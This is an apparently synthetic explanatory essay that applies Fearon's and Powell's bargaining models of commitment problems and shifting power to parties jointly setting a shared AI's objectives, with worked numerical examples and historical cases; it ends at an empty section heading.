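# Shifting Power and the Commitment Problem in Bargains over a Shared AI's Objectives

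## What it means to bargain over a shared AI's goals

In a bargain over a shared AI's objectives, two or more parties agree to build or run one AI system together and jointly decide what it should aim at. Each party is a principal, meaning a person, company or state on whose behalf the AI acts. Such an agreement can break down even when every principal likes its terms. If running the AI will make one principal stronger, the others have reason to doubt that this principal will keep to the terms afterwards, and they may leave or attack while they still can.

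Political scientists developed the theory of this fear to explain wars. James Fearon (1995) gave the theory its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell traced the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and party politics in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The theory reached AI research later. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, drew on international relations to plan work on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.

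### What the principals have to settle

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine two or more principals who are considering building one agent together and want to know how much it will prioritise each of them. The standard answer is to give each principal a goal weight, a number for how much the AI counts that principal's interests. The AI scores every available action for each principal, multiplies each score by that principal's weight, and takes the action with the highest total.

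Principal A is the declining party, which expects to grow weaker, and principal B is the rising party. (Fearon's article uses the letters the other way round.) Suppose one action is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, and another is worth 4 to A and 9 to B. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted totals are 6 and 6.5, so the AI takes the second action, which B prefers. If A's weight rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.4, the totals become 6.8 and 6, and the AI takes the first action instead. Principals who expect the AI to make millions of such choices have good reason to bargain over small differences in the weights. Critch and Russell also prove that fixed weights are not the best arrangement when the principals hold different beliefs about the world.

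A weight in the AI's objectives does little to protect a principal on its own. If the AI runs in B's data centre, answers B's engineers first and accepts retraining only from B, a half weight is worth much less than half to A. So the principals also bargain over access (who may use the system and who may copy it) and over compute, the chips and electricity it runs on. They bargain over forbidden uses, which can be hard to define. Both sides may welcome drug discovery and rule out weapons design, but basic physics is useful for both energy and weapons. They also bargain over the right to change the goals later, because whoever holds that right can undo most of the other terms.

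Bargaining over an AI's goals gets harder with more principals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what people want from it, as a negotiation among principals whose values may conflict. As their number grows, the values they all share are reduced to abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to specify what an AI should do. But the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell studied can arise with only two principals.

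### What each could get alone

Suppose a shared AI yields benefits worth 100 a year to A and B together. If they cannot agree, each builds its own, and A gets 40 a year and B gets 30. The total falls because they pay for two AIs instead of one and because they race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks of a race between states: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI.

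The 40 and the 30 are the disagreement payoffs, meaning what each party can secure for itself if bargaining ends and each side acts alone. The bargaining surplus is what there is to divide, less the sum of what the parties can secure alone:

100 − (40 + 30) = 30

A split of 55 for A and 45 for B leaves each of them 15 better off than acting alone. Many other splits would also work, since A will accept any deal that gives it more than 40 and B will accept any that gives it more than 30.

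Most agreements last longer than a year, so the parties also need a way to compare benefits now with benefits later. The discount factor, δ, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's benefits relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year counts as 90 today, the same benefit a year later counts as 81, and an endless stream of 100 a year counts as 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. A deal at 55 a year is therefore worth 550 to A, compared with 400 for going alone indefinitely. But only 55 of the 550 arrives this year, and the other 495 is promised for later years.

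### Why any of these deals should fail

Fearon showed that two parties both expecting to gain from a fight does not explain why they fight. Fighting uses up resources whoever wins, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result in advance. In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning, with the winner taking the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and both would do better with any division that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

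The general version is nearly as short. Treat the thing in dispute as 1. Let A's chance of winning a fight be p, and let the fight cost A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, measured in the same units. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Conflict imposes losses on both sides, so there is always a range of deals that both should prefer to it. The inefficiency puzzle is that conflicts happen anyway. Fearon had war in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to two companies that could sue each other, poach each other's staff and build rival systems.

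The result rests on three assumptions. There has to be one true probability of winning, neither side can be risk-seeking, and the parties must be able to divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thinks the last assumption rarely fails, even though it looks like the weakest, because parties can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts. On paper, a shared AI's goals are even easier to divide, since a goal weight can take any value, and Critch and Russell let their agent draw lots between whole plans of action. A bargain over an AI's goals therefore probably won't fail because the goals can't be divided.

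### Private information and broken promises

Fearon finds two serious answers to the puzzle. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. In the $100 example, if both players are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80 and won't accept less, so no division can satisfy them both. They can't solve this by sharing what they know, because a player who exaggerates gets a better deal, so the other has no reason to believe what it hears.

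Japan and Russia were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Telling the Russians this might have won concessions, but it might also have given away the war plan, and the Russians would probably have dismissed it as a bluff.

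An AI project is prone to the same problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of it are imprecise. A principal that claims to have a strong private model will get better terms if the others believe it, while one that has such a model and hopes to surprise them with it will keep quiet.

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides disclose everything. A deal that both prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. Suppose A and B agree to the earlier split of 55 for A and 45 for B, but running the shared AI teaches B far more than it teaches A, so that by next year B could get 60 alone and A only 10. The surplus from sharing is still 30, but B can now demand 85, and A does better to accept the remaining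 15 than to walk out. Both could foresee this when they signed, so A would be foolish to rely on B's promise to stick to 45, even if B made it sincerely.

A might therefore choose to defect now, which means leaving the agreement or secretly breaking it, for example by building a separate AI. If the parties are states, A might also consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (In a preemptive attack, the attacker thinks its rival is about to strike and that going first brings an advantage.) Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Powell gives a condition for how large the shift in power must be, relative to the bargaining surplus, before A prefers to fight.

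Europe in 1914 illustrates the commitment problem and the limits of what it explains. Germany and Austria feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans if that would have removed a reason to attack it. Fearon judges that such a promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it, and a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there whatever its wider ambitions, forcing Austria to give way. He does not claim that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble on that.

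Powell puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information, mainly because civil wars last so long. A quarter of them go on for ten years or more, and a tenth for over twenty-five. After years of fighting, each side has a fair idea of what the other can do, so private information is unlikely to be what keeps them fighting. Powell calls this emphasis a research "bet" and allows that private information may well explain the start of many conflicts. The distinction matters a great deal in practice for a bargain over an AI, because inspectors, shared test results and open books could greatly reduce private information but would leave B just as free to ask for 85.

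### What an AI adds

Commitment problems arise wherever power shifts, and a shared AI makes them worse in several ways. One is that what A and B are dividing is itself a source of power. Fearon noticed the same feature in strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession that looks small today can change who wins the next dispute. If B receives more access to an AI that writes software, designs weapons or helps to build its own successor, B gets both this year's benefits and a stronger position in next year's negotiation.

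The gains may also come quickly and unevenly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. At the extreme, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against all others and keep doing so. They doubt that this is possible, but they think the fear of it could drive states to act. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage expects that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

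Fearon is among the sceptics, at least where nuclear powers are concerned. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States or China, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the terms above, a state's nuclear arsenal limits how far its disagreement payoff can fall. This is a strong argument against the most alarming versions of the story. It is weaker for a company or a state without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power can still lose ground in trade or technology.

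A can be hurt if the AI's goals are too easy to change later, or too hard. If B's engineers can retrain the system whenever they like, A's goal weight lasts only as long as B chooses to keep it. If nobody can retrain it, any mistake in the original bargain stays in place, and the principals made that bargain before they knew what the AI could do. Brundage describes the worst case of this kind, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. A might fare worst in between, where retraining is possible but takes more chips and engineers than A has left.

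None of this requires B to have bad intentions. In Fearon's model the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. Patell and Guest add that governments and minds do change, and that a state that sincerely wants restraint today may want something else once it has overwhelming power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can alter the payoffs when they believe their survival is at stake. That seems too sweeping. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, who would get it and whether the winner would use it, and a rival with such doubts may need much less reassurance.

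AI could also make promises easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems might help monitor agreements and let states bind themselves. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that others can exploit an agent that has committed itself, and that rivals may race to commit first.

### Where the evidence comes from

Rival states do not yet share a powerful AI, so there is no record of how often such bargains fail. Most of the evidence is about what people did when power was shifting between them, and it comes from states deciding whether to fight, factions in civil wars deciding whether to disarm, and companies pooling technology with a competitor. The other source is formulas for what follows from certain assumptions. Applying either to a shared AI is an argument by analogy, and some of the analogies are loose. A company can sue its partner, for instance,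 but a great power usually has no court to go to. Even for war, the evidence is limited. The strongest statistical support Powell could cite comes from American state politics, where settled rules decide who holds power, and Powell left open how much real conflict shifting power explains.

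## When an expected shift in power breaks a bargain

B's demand for 85, after it had promised to stick to 45, does not by itself explain why A would leave, because both saw the demand coming and B could have compensated A in advance, for instance by giving A all of the first year's benefits. Sometimes, though, B cannot offer enough compensation to keep A in. Fearon (1995) showed how the offer can fall short. Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) turned the idea into a general condition, and his *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) used it to explain both preventive and preemptive war.

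### What A can secure today

Powell's two parties divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in every period. With yearly periods and δ = 0.9, as before, the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − δ) = 10. The parties can agree on this year's split, but neither can bind itself to a split for later years. Either can start a conflict at any time, which destroys a fraction d of each year's benefits. The winner keeps all of what is left, and the loser gets nothing.

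Let p now be B's chance of prevailing, so that A's chance is 1 − p. A's disagreement payoff, if it starts the conflict today, is

M_A = (1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

With p = 0.4 and d = 0.2, A can secure 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 and B can secure 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2. Together they can secure 8 out of 10, so the bargaining surplus is 2, the amount a conflict would destroy.

### The most B can credibly promise

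To keep A in, B has to offer it at least 4.8. This year B can hand over everything, which is worth 1. For later years B's offer has a ceiling. Suppose B's chance of prevailing rises by Δ next year and then stays at the new level. From then on B can secure

M_B′ = (p + Δ)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

by starting a conflict itself, so it will never settle for less. A can count on whatever remains and no more, because B would do better to break any larger promise. The most that B can credibly offer today is therefore

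1 + δ × [1 / (1 − δ) − M_B′]

A prefers conflict when M_A is larger than this. The condition becomes easier to read after some rearranging. This year's benefits plus the discounted value of all later ones make up the whole stream, so A fights when

M_A + δM_B′ > 1 / (1 − δ)

In words, what A can seize today and what B will be able to seize next year add up to more than there is. Subtracting M_B, B's disagreement payoff today, from both sides gives Powell's own version:

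δM_B′ − M_B > 1 / (1 − δ) − (M_A + M_B)

The left side is the growth in B's disagreement payoff from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. The bargain has to fail when that growth exceeds the surplus.

### Two sizes of shift

If B's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6, B can secure 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 next year. The most B can promise A today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4.8) = 5.68. A could get only 4.8 from a conflict, so A accepts the shift.

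If B's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.8, B will be able to secure 6.4, and its best credible offer drops to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.4) = 4.24. A fights, because a conflict now is worth 4.8 to it. Yet both would prefer some deals to a conflict now, which is worth only 3.2 to B. For example, a fixed split of 55% for A and 45% for B would be worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B. But B can't credibly promise to keep to that split, because a year later it could get 6.4 by fighting, against 4.5 from its 45%.

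The turning point lies between the two cases. Putting the formulas for M_A, M_B and M_B′ into Powell's condition gives

Δ > [d / (1 − d) + (1 − δ)p] / δ

which is (0.25 + 0.04) / 0.9, or about 0.32. For parties so patient that δ is nearly 1, it falls to d / (1 − d) = 0.25. A rise of 0.3 would therefore be safe at δ = 0.9 but fatal between very patient parties. This is the reverse of what usually happens when people deal with each other repeatedly, where patience helps because cheating today costs a lot of cooperation later. Here B's best payment is one full year of benefits, and the more the parties care about all the other years, the less that single year counts. Powell also shows that the condition can never hold in a situation that repeats without changing.

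### Who gets the surplus later

The 5.68 that keeps A in the bargain is based on a assumption favorable to A, that B will accept only the 4.8 it could have won by fighting and leave A the whole surplus every year. This is reasonable in the version Powell uses, where A makes all the offers. In Fearon's version, the rising party makes the demands and leaves the other party only what that party could get from a war.

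In the example, the outcome depends heavily on who sets the later terms. After a shift of 0.2, A could secure only 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 by fighting. If B leaves it no more than that, the best A can hope for today is 1 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 3.88, so it fights even though the shift is below the 0.32 threshold. Even if they split the later surplus evenly, A gets 4.78, just short of the 4.8 it expects from fighting now. When B makes the demands, the threshold falls to about 0.07. Powell's condition therefore identifies the bargains that must fail, but others may fail after much smaller shifts. Principals who share an AI would have good reason to argue about who drafts the new terms when the old ones expire.

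### Fighting with full information

A and B agree on p, Δ and d, and Fearon points out that their agreement about the coming shift helps cause the fight. He illustrates the declining side's fear of a worse peace with the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States had no reason to expect Iraq to invade American territory, even if Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia. In his reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to drive a much harder bargain.

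Learning more about the other side can even bring a conflict closer, as Powell argues it did for Britain before the Second World War. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more certain that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Powell admits that his argument rests on a judgement about what would have happened if everyone had known everything, and that Hitler might have delayed the attack on Poland if he had been sure Britain would fight.

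A has a commitment problem too. If A could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept B's larger demands, B could not use its new strength to get a better deal, and A would have no reason to attack now. But B knows that next year A will lose less by giving in than by fighting.

### When striking first is an advantage

Fearon compares preemptive war to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated encounters do not help, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate later.

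Powell puts this into the same terms as before. Suppose B prevails with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if A attacks. B will live with a yearly share x only if x is at least (p + f)(1 − d). A will live with the remaining 1 − x only if that is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Adding the two requirements together, no peaceful split satisfies both when

2f(1 − d) > d

When d = 0.2, the limit on f is 0.125. If f is 0.15, B needs 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and A needs 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Together they need 1.04, which is more than the total of 1.

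For very patient parties, the condition for a lasting shift in power is Δ(1 − d) > d, so 2f has taken the place of Δ. Powell explains that choosing to bargain itself shifts power, because a party that bargains today gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to the other side, which moves the odds by 2f.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars on its own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that the advantage shrinks the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems harder to solve. He also limits the argument to advantages that improve the attacker's odds. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but does not vanish. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely,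 war can become less attractive to everyone.

### What the symbols mean for a shared AI

| Symbol | In Powell's model | For a shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| p | B's chance of winning | B's chance of ending up setting the AI's goals alone |
| Δ | The rise in that chance | What B gains by learning to run and retrain the AI without A |
| d | The share of benefits that conflict destroys | Duplicated computing, lost staff, delays and legal costs |
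| δ | The value of next period relative to this one | How much the principals care about the next term of the agreement |
| f | The edge from attacking first | The edge from copying the system, or locking the other out, first |

Powell counts lawsuits and strikes, as well as wars, among the costly uses of power, and one of his cases comes from party politics. A party in office that expects to lose the next election may surround its policy with procedures that its opponents can't easily undo. These rigid procedures also hurt the party, because it can no longer adjust the policy. Similarly, A might use its last months of influence over training to make the AI's goals very hard to change, knowing that this would make the system less useful.

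Winning doesn't have to be all or nothing either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, reads p as either the chance of getting everything or the share each side ends up with. On average, both readings give the same result. If A and B split and build separate AIs, A's 0.6 can represent its share of what the two systems produce. The two readings aren't equivalent for a principal that can't risk losing everything, such as, perhaps, a state that fears for its survival.

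The assumption that conflict settles the division for good fits this case worst. Winning a war may stop a rival's rise, but leaving a joint project usually won't. Suppose A leaves and B's position still improves by 0.4 next year. A then gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 this year and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in each later year, which is worth 1.92 in total. Staying was worth up to 4.24. On these numbers, A should stay and take what it can. Fear of decline gives A a good reason to leave only if leaving also lets it slow B down, perhaps by taking key engineers with it, cutting off chips or winning an injunction.

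The cost of conflict may not last as long as Powell assumes. Running two AIs instead of one costs more every year, which fits a permanent d, but a lawsuit is a large one-time cost. Fearon treats the cost of war as a one-time cost too, and if the parties are very patient, it is almost nothing compared with the endless stream of benefits they are fighting over. Any rise in power is then enough to start a war in his version, where the rising party also takes the whole surplus.

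Companies can at least turn to courts and arbitrators. Powell points out that two firms in a contract dispute will both prefer arbitration to a trial if it gives each about the same chance of winning at a lower cost. The arbitration has to be binding, or the loser will go to court anyway. Where courts can hold B to a split for later years, much of the commitment problem goes away.

The size and speed of the shift in power are the hardest to judge. The example needs B's chance of prevailing to jump by a quarter to a third before the two can renegotiate. If the same rise comes in small steps, A may accept each of them. Powell suspected that economic growth moves military power too slowly to cause wars this way, though he thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. An AI that gave one principal a decisive strategic advantage would easily shift power fast enough.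 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay about rival states with separate AIs, puts the chance above 50% that a state which builds superintelligence alone will gain such an advantage, and argues that no earlier promise could then bind it. In the example, if B became certain to prevail and could do so without any damage, the most it could credibly offer A would be the first year's benefits, which are worth 1, while A can get 4.8 by fighting now. But the 50% figure is one writer's guess, and the argument works for a shared AI only if B can take sole control of it.

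### Paying in advance, or borrowing to do so

In the case where A fights, B's best offer is 4.24 and A wants 4.8, a gap of only 0.56, or a bit more than half a year's benefits. If B closed the gap, B would still keep 5.2 in today's terms, compared with 3.2 from a conflict. Powell's result depends on B being unable to close it, because B can draw only on what the two are currently dividing.

For many real principals that seems too strict. A large company with other profitable businesses could pay 0.56 out of its reserves. How large a shift in power an advance payment can offset also depends on how much of the total arrives early. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides use a game with two rounds, so half of the total arrives in the first. The bargain then fails only if the rising party's chance of winning more than doubles, even though that party takes the whole surplus in the second round. A chance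 of 0.4, for example, would have to rise above 0.8.

A principal without reserves could borrow. *War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, adds a bond market to the standard model. In their example, a state expects to have an even chance of winning a future war that would cost half a year's resources, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The state's future position is then worth about nine years of resources today. If it could borrow against all of that, the usual model would include only a tenth of what it could offer.

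Krainin and colleagues find that some wars remain. Lenders want interest, and when interest rates are high the rising state may prefer to fight. Lenders also worry that the rise may never happen. If it has a one in ten chance, and the borrower can repay only if it happens, the lender must ask for ten times the loan plus interest. So of two shifts with the same average size, an unlikely, extreme one is harder to finance than a likely, moderate one. They give nuclear weapons programmes as an example. A race to build a far more capable AI could easily have the same low chance of success and enormous prize. Krainin and colleagues leave a test against real borrowing to later work.

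B also needs a reason to repay a bank when it won't keep its word to A. Krainin and colleagues assume that a borrower pays whenever it can, because it wants to be able to borrow again. They show that this assumption makes little sense if the lender is A, and that loans from other states in the same network of possible wars can't always keep the peace, so the money has to come from someone outside the contest. That seems plausible for two companies with access to ordinary investors. A company could also sell shares, which would leave investors with the risk that its expected rise in power never comes. Outside lending is less plausible for a state that expects a decisive advantage, since it might never need a lender again. A would also have to worry that B could take the payment back.

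Some concessions would reduce the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away part of its new strength. He sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that won territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

### Principals that are not of one mind

Powell and Fearon mostly treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. But a company has executives, investors and staff who may want different things, and a government has rival parties. Powell shows that such divisions can cause a conflict where a united state would have kept the peace.

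In that model, a faction holds power in one state and must give the other faction a minimum share of whatever the state gets. Suppose A's current leaders keep 80% while in charge and would get 20% if they lost their position. They expect a 40% chance of keeping it if they settle with B, and a 90% chance if they fight and win. As before, A's chance of winning is 0.6 and conflict destroys 0.2 of the benefits, here counted over a single period. B would concede at most 0.68. The leaders would get 44% of that on average, or about 0.30, while fighting would give them about 0.36. They therefore fight, even though B is not getting stronger and A as a whole would do better to settle.

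The shift in power is now inside A, between its leaders and the other faction. That faction would promise the leaders a larger share in return for peace, but it couldn't be trusted to keep that promise once it was in charge. An executive who expects the board to replace them if the joint AI goes ahead would be in a similar position to A's leaders. The same reasoning can also favour peace, because leaders who expect to lose their jobs if they fight may accept a decline that their company or country would do better to resist.

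Powell also argues that a bargain can break without any shift in power between A and B, because keeping the peace costs money, which his main model leaves out. In 1953 President Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterring the Soviet Union would work, but he worried that the cost of doing so forever might drive the United States to war. If the parties are very patient, at least one side prefers conflict when their combined spending on guarding against each other exceeds what a conflict would destroy. With d = 0.2, a shared AI would reach that point if backups, audits and security used up more than a fifth of its benefits every year. Safeguards that reassure A can therefore be too expensive to be worth having.

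### Whether fighting settles anything

In Powell's model, the loser disappears and the dispute ends. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 stopped short of total military victory. If both sides survive, the commitment problem that started the war should remain, which makes it hard to explain why they could make peace after the fighting but not before.

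Their answer is that fighting makes an attack less tempting by destroying some of what the attacker could seize. They replace the single decisive war with a series of battles, between which the two sides can negotiate. In one example, two sides with resources of 30 each fight over a prize worth 12. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of causing one side to collapse. They can't make peace at first, because whoever stops fighting invites a surprise attack, and a successful attack would gain too much. After twelve battles there is less left to seize, and a peace can hold.

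By then each side has 24. Either could have handed over the whole prize at the start and kept 30. But the chance that both survive twelve battles is about 9%, so even here most wars would end with one side's collapse.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev also conclude that a large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause a war. The size of the shift depends partly on how hard each side would hit back, and a credible threat of a long war can deter a surprise attack. That threat is hard to make credible because each side knows the other would want to end a long war early. Their model deals with surprise attacks, but they expect the conclusion to apply to other shifts in power.

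This objection weakens Powell's account of how conflicts end more than his account of how they begin. It also suggests that A and B could spend years in court over a shared AI that loses value as newer systems overtake it, and settle once there was little left worth taking.

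## When today's share of control decides tomorrow's bargaining power

In Powell's model of a declining and a rising party, B grows stronger for reasons outside the bargain. With a shared AI, much of B's new strength could come from the terms of the bargain, since control of the system is a source of power. Fearon (1996) studied bargains of this kind in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. He had in mind mainly states dividing territory, but also firms dividing a market where the larger firm would do better in a price war, and parties choosing an electoral system that will affect their later strength in the legislature.

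Whatever A gives up this year helps B to demand more next year. Fearon shows that such bargains still don't usually collapse at once, because A does better by conceding something than by fighting while its odds are good. In his model, though, A can still end up with nothing.

### How one year's share sets the next year's odds

Let x be B's share of control over the AI, so that A's share is 1 − x, and let each party's yearly benefits equal its share. At the start of each year B announces a new share for itself, which A can accept or contest. If A contests it, B wins with probability p(x). Here x is B's share from last year, because B has not yet had time to turn this year's gain into strength. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and each side loses a one-time amount c, whereas in Powell's model, conflict destroys part of the benefits every year.

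A will accept a new share x′ as long as

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − c ≤ (1 − x′) + δ × [(1 − p(x′)) / (1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what A can expect from a contest now. The right side is one more year of peaceful benefits, plus the discounted value of a contest next year at the new odds. B asks for the x′ that makes the two sides equal.

If p is continuous, meaning that a small change in share changes the odds only slightly, B can always find a demand that A will just tolerate. B prefers making that demand to provoking a fight, because peace avoids the losses from conflict and B keeps the gain. Fearon proves that the two then never fight, provided that shares are finely divisible and neither side is risk-seeking.

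### Losing everything one percent at a time

Suppose B's chance of prevailing equals its share, so p(x) = x. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 1, a full year's total benefits, and start from an even split. A contest now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A. If B demands 0.51 instead, A keeps 0.49 this year and could contest next year for 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, which is worth 3.51 today. Since 0.49 + 3.51 = 4, A gives in. B can take another 0.01 the next year for the same reason, and so on until A has no share left. In general, B can take c(1 − δ)² each year.

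After forty years A has a tenth of the control left. A contest is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so A has no reason to resist even if B asks for all the rest. (Fearon's formula keeps the slices at 0.01 to the end, which would take ten more years.) A has lost this control without a fight and without making a mistake. In the first year, the whole process is worth 4 to A, exactly as much as a fight, because a benefit forty years away counts for only about 1.5% of its full value.

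A resists more than it would if control had no effect on power. With the odds fixed at one half, B could demand 0.6 at once and keep it forever, and A's remaining 0.4 a year would also be worth 4. When control affects power, B needs ten years to reach 0.6. Fearon concludes that the long-run consequences make A resist more but don't stop its gradual loss of control.

Control of an AI might turn into power much faster than control of territory does, but the speed makes little difference in this model. If the parties renegotiated every month and a conflict still destroyed a full year's benefits, B would gain about 0.0009 a month, or 0.011 a year. A more destructive conflict or less patience matters much more. Doubling c doubles the slice, and lowering δ to 0.8 makes it four times as large. A company that is short of cash, or a government that doesn't plan past the next election, could therefore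 lose its share quite quickly.

### How strongly power follows control

The slide depends on how much a change in share alters the odds. Fearon uses a straight line through the even split, with slope b:

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx

With b = 0.5, a rise of 0.1 in B's share raises its chance of prevailing by only 0.05. Shares then settle at

½ + c(1 − δ) / (1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.7

At that point B's chance of winning a contest is 0.6. A contest is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to A, the same as keeping a 0.3 share forever, so B cannot take any more. Starting from an even split, B gains about 0.018 in the first year and a little less each year after that. If B started with 0.9, it would have to hand some control back, because A would rather fight than keep a share of only 0.1.

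With a steep slope, shares move away from the balance point, which is 0.4 when b = 2. If B's share starts above 0.4, B ends up with everything. B gains only about 0.005 in the first year, but its gains keep growing, and A has nothing left after a little over twenty years. A shift that leaves A with nothing can therefore begin with a smaller demand than one that stops at 0.7, so A can learn very little from the size of B's first request. If B's share starts below 0.4, it shrinks even though B makes all the proposals, because B must keep appeasing A.

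Fearon ties this to an old idea in the study of war, the balance between offence and defence. Under offence dominance, a little extra territory greatly improves a state's odds of winning, while under defence dominance even a small state can defend itself well. He suggests that nuclear weapons may have created defence dominance among the major powers. Nobody has measured how steeply bargaining power rises with the share of control over a shared AI. The rise would probably be steep if control of the current system let B build a much better one, and shallow if A kept strong engineers, plenty of chips and a working system of its own.

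### Who may change the terms

B's sole right to announce new shares matters a great deal in some of these cases and hardly at all in others. Fearon calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather fight at the present odds than keep its present share forever. When b = 0.5, B is dissatisfied if its share is below 0.3, and A is dissatisfied if B's share is above 0.7. Under any bargaining procedure in which both sides can always choose to fight and shares move in only one direction, any peaceful path from a start that is not too lopsided ends between those limits, where neither side wants to fight. When b = 2, if B already holds 0.65, it will eliminate A, or nearly so, under any such procedure.

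When p(x) = x, neither party is ever dissatisfied, and A's ruin depends entirely on B's right to set the terms. Fearon conjectures that a split neither side would fight over will last if every change needs both sides' consent. A right to keep the old terms could therefore be worth more to A than a few extra points of goal weight, but only if B respected it. In Fearon's account, B gains by seizing territory and daring A to take it back, and B could do the same here by quietly using more than its agreed share of the chips.

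### Small payments and small threats

Gradual concessions can also be monetary. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, consider a stronger party, B, that demands payment in return for peace. A single large payment doesn't help, since B can take it and then demand more. A continuing stream works better because B would lose the remaining payments by attacking.

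This can work even if each payment makes B stronger. In one example, a war would bring B 1 + t / (1 + t) a year, where t is the yearly payment B is receiving at the time. Payments rise until B gets as much from peace as it could from war, at about 1.62. In another example, war could always bring B 2 a year more than it is receiving, so its demands have no limit. If both parties are also risk-averse, no peaceful arrangement lasts, because A dreads the later payments so much that it prefers to fight early.

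Fearon's bargains stay peaceful even when the parties are risk-averse, because conflict in his model is a gamble in which either side could lose everything. In Schwarz and Sonin's example of a bargain that fails, everyone knows how the war will end, and the risk lies in staying at peace. A principal deciding whether to leave a shared AI might face either situation. A government with a decent national system to fall back on would know roughly what it would lose by leaving, so fear of a long decline in its influence over the shared AI could easily persuade it to go.

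Schwarz and Sonin find that threats, too, work better in small pieces. The French diplomat d'Eon de Beaumont held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries, so the French crown at first dismissed his demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints, and France let him stay in London with an allowance. Similarly, if B ran the data centre, it might gain little by threatening to shut A out completely, because that would hurt both of them. A threat to slow A's requests for an afternoon would be much more believable.

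*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023) drops Fearon's assumption that B knows exactly how much A will put up with. A's circumstances also vary a little from period to period in ways that B can't see. A slightly harsher demand drives A away only if A is already close to its limit and is having a bad period. This risk is so small that B asks for more. If A stays, B concludes that A can bear still more and raises its demands again, until A quits. The result holds most firmly when A cares less about the future than B does. Small demands can therefore break up a shared project even if A never gets weaker, when the project would have survived if B had known A's limit.

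### Where power jumps

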